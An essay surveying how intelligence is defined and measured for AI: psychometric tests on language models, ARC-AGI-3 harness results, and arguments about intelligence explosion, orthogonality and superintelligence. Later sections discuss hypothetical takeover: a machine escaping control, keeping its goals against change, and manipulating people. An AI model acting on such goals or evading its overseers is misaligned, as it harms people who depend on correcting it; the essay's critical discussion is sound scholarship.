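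Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has this intelligence if it can learn to exceed humans at anything important they can do, and can also do useful things they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This resembles Chollet's view that intelligence is learning efficiency, though Chollet compares machines with people more closely.

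The proposal removes the word "general" but still requires the system to exceed humans. It also requires someone to decide what is important, which means choosing tasks and weights. A system that met the new standard and had learned all those tasks would nearly be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. So the proposal would change researchers' stated goal, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligence is impossible or that the idea makes no sense.

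In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a comment in *Nature* that current AI systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Daily Nous, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say that humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

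They think we should judge machines as we judge other people, by accumulating evidence from conversation and problem-solving. In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they use. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that this is more than we ask of people.

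Several philosophers who commented on Daily Nous disagreed, partly over the role humans play in the definition. Chen and his coauthors say that requiring a body reflects an "anthropocentric bias", because people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Daniel Story replies that their own definition is about what humans can do. If controlling one's movements is a core human cognitive ability, then the alien lacks something the definition requires, however clever it is. Will Conner adds that the alien may be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

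*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the comment slips from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. Psychologists have long used "general intelligence" as a technical term for *g*, the factor behind the correlations between test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated whether their systems have general intelligence with little reference to this work. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, since they base their definition on psychologists' model of human abilities.

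Hendrycks and colleagues' scores put GPT-5 only a little more than halfway to AGI, but they don't necessarily contradict the *Nature* comment, because the two use different standards. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient Henry Molaison could no longer form new long-term memories of facts and events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an IQ test. Hardly anyone would deny that he had general intelligence, though he would have lost most of the marks for storing long-term memories and so couldn't have reached 100% on the AGI scale. A machine with the same deficit could likewise be generally intelligent without matching a well-educated adult.

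## When a human and a machine take the same test, what is being compared?

Henry Molaison's IQ score was informative because psychologists had given such tests to many people before him. They knew which scores tend to go together and what a high score predicts about someone's schoolwork. A language model can take the same test and get the same score, but we would be guessing that the score predicts the same things about the model.

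Suppose a test has ten questions that require recalling facts and ten problems unlike any the test-takers have seen. A person gets six of each right. A model gets all ten recall questions right but solves only two of the problems. Both score 12 out of 20. Anyone who saw only the totals would think they were equally able, although the person solved three times as many of the unfamiliar problems.

A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if, at equal ability, the chance of getting each score is the same in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write this condition as

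F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the ability that the test should measure, y is a level of that ability, and g is a group, such as language models. F gives the chance of scoring at or below a given value. If the equation holds and we know a test-taker's ability, learning which group they belong to doesn't change the score we should expect.

If the test in the example is meant to measure how well someone solves unfamiliar problems, it fails this condition. Suppose that people usually do about as well on one half of the test as on the other. A person who solves two problems will then typically recall about two facts and score about 4. The model also solves two problems but scores 12. At that level of problem-solving ability, a score of 12 is normal for this model but very unlikely for a person.

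Combining the two halves into one score works for people only because their knowledge and problem-solving ability tend to be correlated. Publishing two scores would help, but the problems might be more familiar to the model than they look, because its training text may have included similar ones. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model's correct answer may come from reasoning, memorised patterns or a search with a tool, and that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish these.

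### Personality tests as a trial run

Nobody can observe an ability directly, so researchers look at how people's answers go together. In *factor analysis*, they treat each answer as

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

A question's loading measures how strongly the trait affects the answer. To compare two groups, researchers check whether the same questions measure the same traits in both, then whether the loadings match, then whether the baselines match. If the baselines differ, one group will score higher on a question even when the trait is equally strong in both. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats differences between groups as uninterpretable until the test also passes the baseline check.

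Most studies that have tried this on language models use personality questionnaires rather than intelligence tests. The method is the same for both, and the results show what can go wrong when a test made for people is given to programs.

Sühr and colleagues give an example from a questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits. In a sample of 470 people, a statement about being inventive has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, one of the five traits, so the trait accounts for about 36% (0.60 squared) of the differences in their answers. The researchers then gave all 60 statements to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times. The loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for only about 6% of the differences. The model's answers about being inventive were almost as closely connected with neuroticism. The researchers also had to leave out 18 statements because GPT-4 answered them the same way every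 time.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human figures come from 470 different people and the others come from one model answering a hundred times. If one person filled in the questionnaire a hundred times, the small differences between her answers might not fit the five traits either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They add that an earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), created more variety by having models answer as different characters, and still did not find that the test worked as it does in people.

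Other studies have had similar results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, three language models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points, and their answers didn't show the pattern of five traits. A 2025 study also didn't find the five traits in models' answers. In another, major models refused to answer about 30% of the time, and their scores changed by 5% to 20% when researchers translated the questions. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that rewording the questions also made models' results less consistent than people's.

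A tendency to agree with every statement can make a model look like an average person. Questionnaires often include pairs such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", and score the second in reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to both scores 4 and 2, which average to 3. Human averages are often near the middle of the scale too. A researcher who compared only the averages could report that the model has a typical human personality, even though its answers contradict each other.

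In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), researchers gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, which avoids the problem of testing one model repeatedly. The questionnaires cover personality, values, thinking styles, well-being and more, but the models' answers differed mainly along one dimension. This suggests that scales for separate human traits may not measure separate traits in models.

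Tests designed for models have produced better results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes one in which researchers infer a model's values from its free writing instead of its multiple-choice answers. The results largely matched the pattern that a leading theory of human values predicts. Another test added detailed scenarios in which the model had to choose what to do, and the measured traits were related in sensible ways. So models may well have stable tendencies that human questionnaires fail to detect.

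### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

Sühr and colleagues also apply the argument to intelligence. MMLU, a widely used set of questions for language models, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A company could raise its model's average by training it more on law, but it would be absurd to say this made the model more generally intelligent. A high score can also create false expectations. Someone who passes a bar exam is unlikely to invent court cases, but a model can do well on the exam and still invent them. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing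 fake cases generated by AI.

This is a strong argument against inferring a human trait from a score, but not against comparing performance on a particular task. A hospital can count how many tumours a program and a radiologist each find in a set of scans without knowing whether the same ability produced both results. The scans do need to be like the ones the hospital will meet in practice, because a program's success on one set may not carry over to another in the way a radiologist's would. Sühr and colleagues similarly think benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but doubt that a comparison between people and models on one task will hold on the next.

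### A general factor among models

To claim that models have general intelligence in the psychologists' sense, researchers need to show at least that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. There is plenty of evidence that they do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in models' results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a figure of 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% across five benchmarks, though only 19 models had results on all five. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%.

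This does not show that models have more general intelligence than people. If children aged from five to fifteen were tested on reading, arithmetic and the long jump, their results would be strongly related because older children are better at all three, not because reading and jumping draw on one ability. Similarly, later models are usually better at everything. Krakauer removed this trend over time, and the factor still accounted for 77%. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and amount of training, and Sühr and colleagues suggest that the factor might simply reflect these differences. Many of the thousands of published models are also adaptations of the same few, so a large sample may be much less varied than its size suggests.

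The factor may also be getting weaker. In Krakauer's data it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. But the later group had only four models, and Krakauer calls his results provisional. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single factor, but finds extra connections between tests with similar content and cites an earlier study that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

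Even a very strong factor among models may not be the same factor that psychologists find in people. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from a single capacity that causes it, and psychologists still disagree about whether people have such a capacity. To show that models and people share a factor, researchers would have to give both the same questions and compare the loadings and baselines.

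At the other extreme, *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) presents as a theorem, without proof, that the factor in language models has nothing in common with the human one. In its experiment, eight models took a test modelled on human intelligence tests. All eight got every knowledge question right, so these questions can't be used to rank them, though they may still show that all eight knew the answers.

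### When the test is unfair to the machine

A test can also make a machine look less able than it is. Apes may do badly on a test because a human gives it, and a model may do badly because it can't give its answer in the required form.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish *performance*, how well a system does on a particular occasion, from *competence*, what it can do under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a competent student who panics performs badly. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, suspecting that a model's successes are flukes or feats of memory but treating its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

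In one of their examples, researchers test a model's grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and having it reply with a number. Or they can measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results. A model that fails the first test may have a good grasp of grammar but be bad at answering questions about it, as many people are in their native language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case. A model couldn't answer a question about another person's false belief in the required format, but the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers suggested that it had the relevant ability.

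In another case, after instructions, practice and feedback, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in complicated nested sentences. The models had been given only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with more nesting than the people had faced.

If critics can always blame the test, no failure will count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf offer a reasonable limit on this excuse. A demand of the test excuses a failure only if it lowers the model's performance and is unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers can check the first condition by removing the demand and testing again, as Benjamin Beck did when he raised the strings for his gibbons.

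The second part can be harder to judge. In some letter puzzles, for example, the solver must work out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Models did well on such puzzles but got worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to see analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. Whether the models' worse results count against their ability to see analogies depends on whether keeping count is part of that ability or just something these puzzles require.

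Millière and Rathkopf also warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, their term for dismissing a method because it isn't the human one. In their view, a program that only looks up sums in a list can't add, but one that has learned a general method can, even if no person uses that method. They accept that research has to start by comparing models with people, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. But they don't think a model should have to do something the human way to count as able to do it.

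Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, thinks that critics often compare machines with an idealised picture of people, a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*. Critics say that neural networks need too many examples, that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and that they collect rewards without learning the task. Buckner replies that people learn from more examples than common sense supposes, that human decisions are opaque too, and that people are also notorious for chasing rewards, as when a student memorises past exam papers instead of learning chemistry. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this bias can affect tests of grammar, when researchers expect near-perfect accuracy from a model but excuse people's mistakes as slips.

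Buckner's point means that researchers should test people under the same conditions as machines, instead of assuming that people would get full marks. It doesn't show that people and machines have these faults to the same degree.

### Which thing took the test?

A name such as "GPT-6 Astra" can refer to several things. The *model* is the trained network, a huge file of numbers that normally stays the same while people use it. A *copy* is one run of the model, such as the one playing a particular game. A *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Someone can also run many copies at once and combine their work.

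The difference became important in September 2026, when ARC Prize, the organisation behind François Chollet's ARC tests, published ARC-AGI-3 results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, not only on the percentage of games completed.

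ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and it condenses a long history so that the model can go on using earlier work. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before acting:

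| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. It also cost less to run, because it didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

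OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans behind those moves, and it lost the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show that such changes can make a big difference.

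Neither score belongs to Astra alone. A harness has to show the model the game and pass on its moves, so without one the model would score nothing. Because the file of numbers doesn't change during a game, whatever a copy learns about the rules has to be in the text or reasoning that the harness keeps. A person playing the same game stores what she learns in her own brain. If she forgot her plans after every move and had only her notes, she would probably do much worse, and we would blame her memory. With Astra, we could blame the model for writing poor notes or the harness for discarding its reasoning.

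ARC Prize thinks both scores are useful for different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter is better for finding out what Astra can do with the features designed for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore labels the two kinds of result separately.

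Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which made it look as if the new model had improved by 92 points. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that Sol got its 7.8% with the Standard harness, and admits that it had published the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

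The human result also depends on how it is measured. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the records that the average tester would have scored only 48%. Both claims can be true because a game counts as solvable by humans even if many people fail at it. ARC Prize also reports that, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who gave up and is harder to beat than the average tester.

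### Copies and teams

A person continues to exist after taking a test, but a copy of a model may exist only for a single game. Different copies produced Astra's results on different games, so no single copy earned the overall score. The score is more useful for predicting how the next copy will do with the same harness and settings. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on whether to treat a model as an individual, a population or something else, and often decide case by case.

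The choice can change the result. Suppose each copy of a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem, and the copies succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of ten copies solves it is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

So the same model could score 20% or 89%, depending on whether the test-taker is one copy or ten. In practice the gain would often be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Somebody also has to pick out the correct answer. That is easy when the task is finding a password that opens a file, but much harder when it is diagnosing a patient, since ten copies might give four different diagnoses.

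An employer can reasonably compare ten copies of a machine with one person if they cost the same. But this seems unfair as a comparison of intelligence, because ten people would also have more chances than one. If we allow teams of machines, we should also allow teams of people.

### Intelligence in a context

*Extended Intelligence*, by David Barack and Andrew Jaegle, argues that intelligence belongs to agents in contexts, which may include tools, surroundings and other agents. On this view, the test-taker is an agent in a context, so 62.7% and 99.9% are the scores of two different bearers, Astra with one harness and Astra with another.

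Barack and Jaegle start from the idea that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks. A battery, a wire and a socket together are disposed to light a bulb, but none of them has this disposition alone. Otto, the man with the notebook, has Alzheimer's disease, but even without his notes he may eventually reach a museum in Manhattan because the streets form a regular grid. A man with the same illness who loses his phone in a wood may never find his car. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to find the way likewise belongs to Otto in Manhattan, not to Otto alone.

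Something can be necessary for an ability without being part of what has it. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle reply to this objection that we should include only what a particular type of task requires. They would include the street grid as part of what has Otto's ability to find the museum, but not oxygen, because he also needs oxygen to play tennis and do sums.

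Oddly, under this rule, Otto's notebook would no longer count as part of what is intelligent if he used it for directions, recipes and sums alike, because it would then be more like oxygen. A harness that a model uses for everything would not count for the same reason, though it seems more important than one used only for games. Barack and Jaegle don't claim that their rule settles every case.

A less radical view is that the agent has the intelligence, and the context affects what the agent can do with it. If a car can reach 200 kilometres an hour on a dry road, we attribute that speed to the car, not to the car and the road together. But to compare two cars, we still have to test them on the same road. So on both views, anyone comparing a person with a machine has to specify the conditions.

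For Barack and Jaegle, this requirement is strict. If every change of context produced a new bearer, Otto with his notebook in the morning couldn't be more or less intelligent than he is with it in the evening. They avoid this by distinguishing changes that matter from changes that don't. Similarly, when we fit a line to data, we choose a slope and keep it fixed while checking the line against many points. Their comparison of Otto with and without his notebook also relies on choosing what to hold fixed. But they don't say which features those should be, and they think comparisons between agents in different contexts are badly posed.

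Barack and Jaegle imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Old Stone Age, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred has spent years perfecting his craft, while George's factory would keep running even if he stopped paying attention. George makes far better tools and would do better on a modern intelligence test, for which he has prepared, but many people would still be tempted to call Fred more intelligent. Imagining both of them growing up in George's world might not settle the question. Barack and Jaegle point out that Fred's success also depended on his family's status and his willingness to obey a master for years, which might not help him there.

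There may be an answer to how Fred would have done in George's world, even if we never learn it. With programs, we can often find out. Researchers can run Astra and another model with the same harness, games and time limit. They can't put a person in exactly the same position, because a person can't switch off their memory or start reading the game as text.

### What may the human use?

When a human and a machine take the same test, giving both the same equipment isn't always fair. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, whereas Astra could keep notes even with the Standard harness. This is less of an advantage for the machine than it sounds, because the testers attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, and most people can remember what happened in a ten-minute game without notes. A model that couldn't keep anything between moves would have to start again each time. Giving people a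 tool that runs computer code would also make little difference to most of them in a game that short.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest matching the demands that a test makes on each side beyond the ability it is testing. For the games, this would mean letting both players remember what they have learned, in whatever way each can. Letting the model retain its reasoning seems fair by this standard, because people already retain theirs. It is less clear how the standard applies to the tools Astra wrote in another ARC Prize experiment, where it could run its own code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and others to deal with combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly with its human testers' results.

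Which tools a test should allow also depends on what we want to know. Barack and Jaegle note that a mathematics exam with a calculator requires different skills from one without. A teacher who wants to know whether a child can multiply should not allow a calculator, but an engineering firm should let applicants use one, because they will have one at work. For the same reason, a test of whether a program can replace an accountant should allow the accountant a spreadsheet. METR's time horizons would also change if the people it timed had better tools.

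If people may use any tool that exists, they may use the machine they are competing with. Barack and Jaegle use a similar idea to argue that AGI in the strict sense is impossible. They consider a machine that is better than the smartest human at everything people now do. They reply that people in a world with such a machine would have it as part of their own context, so it would be unfair to compare the machine with people who lack it.

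We can still meaningfully ask whether a machine can outperform people who don't have it, and Genewein and colleagues ask a version of this question when they restrict their human experts to the technology of 2010. A company that wants to know whether its accountants still add anything, however, should compare an accounting program working alone with accountants who use it.

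## Which claims about superintelligence depend on how intelligence is defined?

A company can compare an accounting program with its accountants without defining intelligence, because it only needs to know which keeps better accounts. Predictions about superintelligence are much broader, and most arguments for them use the word "intelligence" at some point. People predict that machines will improve one another explosively, that such machines will be dangerous, that they could have any goal, and that they will solve our biggest problems. Some also assume that whoever is most intelligent should be in charge.

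We can test how much one of these arguments depends on the word "intelligence" by replacing it with the particular ability the argument needs. If the argument still works, it doesn't matter whether only living things are intelligent, whether the standard for intelligence varies between kinds of things, or whether the word names different capacities in people and machines.

### An intelligence explosion

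Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, which could do the same in turn. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it told them how to control it.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument in steps in *The Singularity*. He used "AI" for a machine of at least human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse:

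1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allowed that something could get in the way at any step, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

The comparison with a mouse seems to require a scale that includes mice, humans and machines. Chalmers knew that many people doubt such a scale exists, and he argued that an intelligence explosion requires a *self-amplifying* capacity instead, one where a system with more of the capacity can create systems with proportionately more of it. The ability to design AI systems is the obvious candidate.

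If we replace intelligence with this ability, objections about kinds become much weaker. Even if only living things can be intelligent, a program that wrote better AI programs than any engineer would still start the process. It would do so even if it used methods that no person uses, or if its ability was ordinary for a machine.

How much each improvement helps with the next matters much more. If each machine is 10% better at design than its designer, the 25th machine is about eleven times as good as the people who designed the first. But if each gain is only half as large as the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines never get more than about 21% better than those people. Machines improve machines in both cases, so that alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

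David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that we should expect the gains to shrink because good ideas get harder to find. He cites an estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The percentages make sense only if we can measure design ability. This is a much smaller assumption than that there is a scale for intelligence in general, since we could compare how much computing power two designs need to reach the same score on a test.

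The narrower argument also supports a narrower conclusion, that an explosion in the ability to design AI would give us superb designers of AI. For a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, these designers would have to make systems that are also better at science, at dealing with people and at nearly everything else. Chalmers therefore added the premise that the self-amplifying capacity correlates with the other capacities we care about. That is plausible, because a good designer could aim for those capacities, but some would improve more slowly because they take longer to test. Checking whether advice about marriage is good may take years, for example, while checking whether code runs can take seconds.

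Chollet raised a more basic objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is situational, meaning that a brain solves problems only as part of a system that includes a body, surroundings and a culture. He asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days on the sea floor. He also thought most human ability lies outside our heads, in books, tools and other people, so a better brain would achieve little by itself.

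Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, replied the same year. He pointed out that human brains evolved for the lives of our distant ancestors but also turned out to be good at many problems those ancestors never faced.

One can also accept Chollet's premise and reject his conclusion. A program that designs AI has surroundings too, including computers, published research and other copies of itself. These suit its work, and it doesn't need to function in unrelated environments. If many copies work together, perhaps we should attribute the ability to the group rather than to any single copy, but Good's argument applies equally well to a group.

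Chollet's other argument is harder to answer. He says that science already improves its own tools, yet progress has stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists has grown enormously. Like the estimate about transistors, this is evidence about how quickly the gains shrink, which we can't learn from any definition of intelligence.

### Danger

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's website, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* answers people who think the danger can't be real if nobody can define intelligence. It points out that over thirty years, humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. It argues that something about human brains must explain the difference, even if nobody can say exactly what.

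Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean what a person or machine can do, especially predicting and steering the world, rather than the process that makes this possible. They compare it to fire, which burns people even if they know nothing about combustion. They say that a machine that did research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have enormous effects whether or not we called it intelligent.

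This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the restriction claim for reassurance. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines will fail, we are safer, but Searle's refusal to call a machine intelligent wouldn't make us safer even if he were right. The answer also works against the different-capacity claim, because a program might predict what people will do by a method quite unlike ours, and its predictions would be just as useful for deceiving them.

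But the answer doesn't show that such a machine will exist. People had seen fires before they had a theory of combustion, but nobody has seen a machine take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this outcome elsewhere in the book, so the missing evidence isn't a fault in their point about definitions, though someone can accept that point and still doubt the danger.

Anyone who claims that superintelligence would itself be dangerous has to show that the dangerous abilities will come together in one system, or in several that cooperate closely. A chess program is far better than any person at chess but threatens nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what will happen when AI is superhuman at scientific discovery, developing technology, manipulating people and strategic planning. If four separate programs each had one of these abilities and acted only on instructions, the danger would come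 mostly from the people using them.

The comparison with chimpanzees gives some reason to expect the abilities to appear together, as they did in people, who can do chemistry without having evolved specifically for it. But people 50,000 years ago probably had brains much like ours and knew no chemistry. Much of the difference between them and us comes from what people have since discovered and written down, as Chollet would expect. A machine could start with much of that knowledge, since language models learn from what people have written.

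AI models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, which is some evidence that their abilities improve together. Programs can also use other programs, so one network doesn't need to contain every ability. Neither fact shows that a model skilled at mathematics will be equally skilled at planning when people are trying to stop it.

A machine could also be very dangerous without outperforming people in nearly every domain, as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. One that was bad at poetry and humor might still design a deadly virus. Arguments that there is no single scale of intelligence, such as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, are therefore no reason to think that we are safe from such a machine.

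### Great intelligence with any goal

Danger also depends on what a machine would try to do. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. His example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have a reason to turn everything, including us, into paperclips, even if it didn't hate anyone.

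Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, think the usual argument for existential risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". They summarise the argument roughly like this:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and we would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So a superintelligence that we can't control may have a goal that leads to our extinction.

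Müller and Cannon say the claim about losing control requires *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to think about anything, including which goals are worth having. The claim about goals requires only *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If they are right, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, so its conclusion doesn't follow. If the word has the same meaning throughout, they think at least one premise is false.

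The natural reply is to use the instrumental meaning in both premises. Bostrom said that by "intelligence" he meant something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. This skill can be very broad. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would have to understand factories, electricity, governments and the people who might switch it off. If it understood these much better than we do, we could well lose control of it, even if it never considered whether paperclips were worth making.

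Olle Häggström (2021), a mathematician, went further in a reply to Müller and Cannon, arguing that a machine could think about its goals and still keep them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge any new goal by its current one, and adopting a new goal would lead to fewer paperclips. People sometimes reason the same way. Hardly any mother would take a pill that made her stop loving her children, even if she believed she would be perfectly happy afterwards.

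People do change their goals after thinking about them, though. Someone may spend years trying to get rich and then decide that it was never worth the effort. Müller and Cannon could argue that a machine able to think about everything would also make discoveries of this kind. This depends on whether reasoning alone can give anyone a new goal, which philosophers have disputed at least since David Hume. One can define intelligence so that it includes caring about the right things, and then nothing very intelligent can have a terrible goal. Under that definition we couldn't call the paperclip machine very intelligent, but it could still do all the same things.

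*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* mentions a related argument, that a maximally intelligent system would understand our intentions and so couldn't go against them. But understanding someone's intentions doesn't prevent acting against them. A con man, for example, has to understand very well what his victims want in order to cheat them.

One can also question the thesis by denying that a machine can have goals at all. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, argues that our concept of intelligence comes from experience with living creatures, whose brains exist mainly to keep their bodies alive, and that "superintelligence" still has no coherent meaning. Like Jaeger, he thinks that only something that maintains itself, as organisms do, can have its own aims. A true agent would have its own values, which programmers could influence only in limited ways, much as adults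 influence children.

Bruiger thinks people want a machine to be both a tool that serves them and an agent that needs no supervision, and that they probably can't have both. This serious worry about control doesn't depend on his view of organisms. A program with an aim it got from a careless programmer can do as much damage as one whose aim is its own. For example, a program asked to cut a hospital's costs might turn away the sickest patients.

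Both meanings of "intelligence" that Müller and Cannon distinguish could apply to a person or a machine, so one could accept their criticism and still reject the restriction, standard and different-capacity claims.

### Promises that it will solve our problems

Predictions of great benefit depend on intelligence at least as much as predictions of disaster do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that we will eventually fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover all of physics. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophical paper, quotes him and asks whether such hopes justify taking large risks now. Some people want to build data centres faster, despite the centres' energy and water use, because they expect superintelligence to solve the climate crisis later.

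The paper's main objection, like Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, is that intelligence has no single scale. It adds that more of an ability isn't always better, because it can use more energy or leave an animal with too much information to sort through. Anyone who promises benefits should therefore say in what respects the machine will be superintelligent and why that would help with the problem they want it to solve.

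The author then considers two kinds of machine. The first has every form of intelligence to the highest possible degree. It might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build it, and its calculations might take so long that the answer would come too late to address climate change. The second is more limited and easier to build, but it may lack the abilities that the problem requires.

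This leaves out many machines in between. Bostrom's superintelligence only has to be much better than people in virtually all domains, which is far less than having every ability to the highest possible degree. The paper also lists generating text, playing chess and predicting protein structures as examples of what AI can do, and expresses doubt that fluency with language will lead to other abilities. Language models have since done very well at olympiad mathematics and programming, which weakens that doubt, though neither skill is much like persuading governments to cut emissions.

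The paper's strongest argument is about coordination. Problems such as poverty and climate change persist partly because many people would have to act against their own short-term interests to solve them. A solution has to work, be morally acceptable, and come at a reasonable cost and in time. Even a known solution may not reach everyone who needs it. Doctors have had a good measles vaccine since the 1960s, yet measles killed about 100,000 people in 2023, most of them young children. A better vaccine might help, but the existing one would have been enough for many of those children.

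A promised benefit of superintelligence is harder to separate from the danger the more it depends on getting people to do things. If a superintelligence had superhuman social skills, it could perhaps persuade everyone to cooperate, but Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to fear a machine that can change the minds of billions of people.

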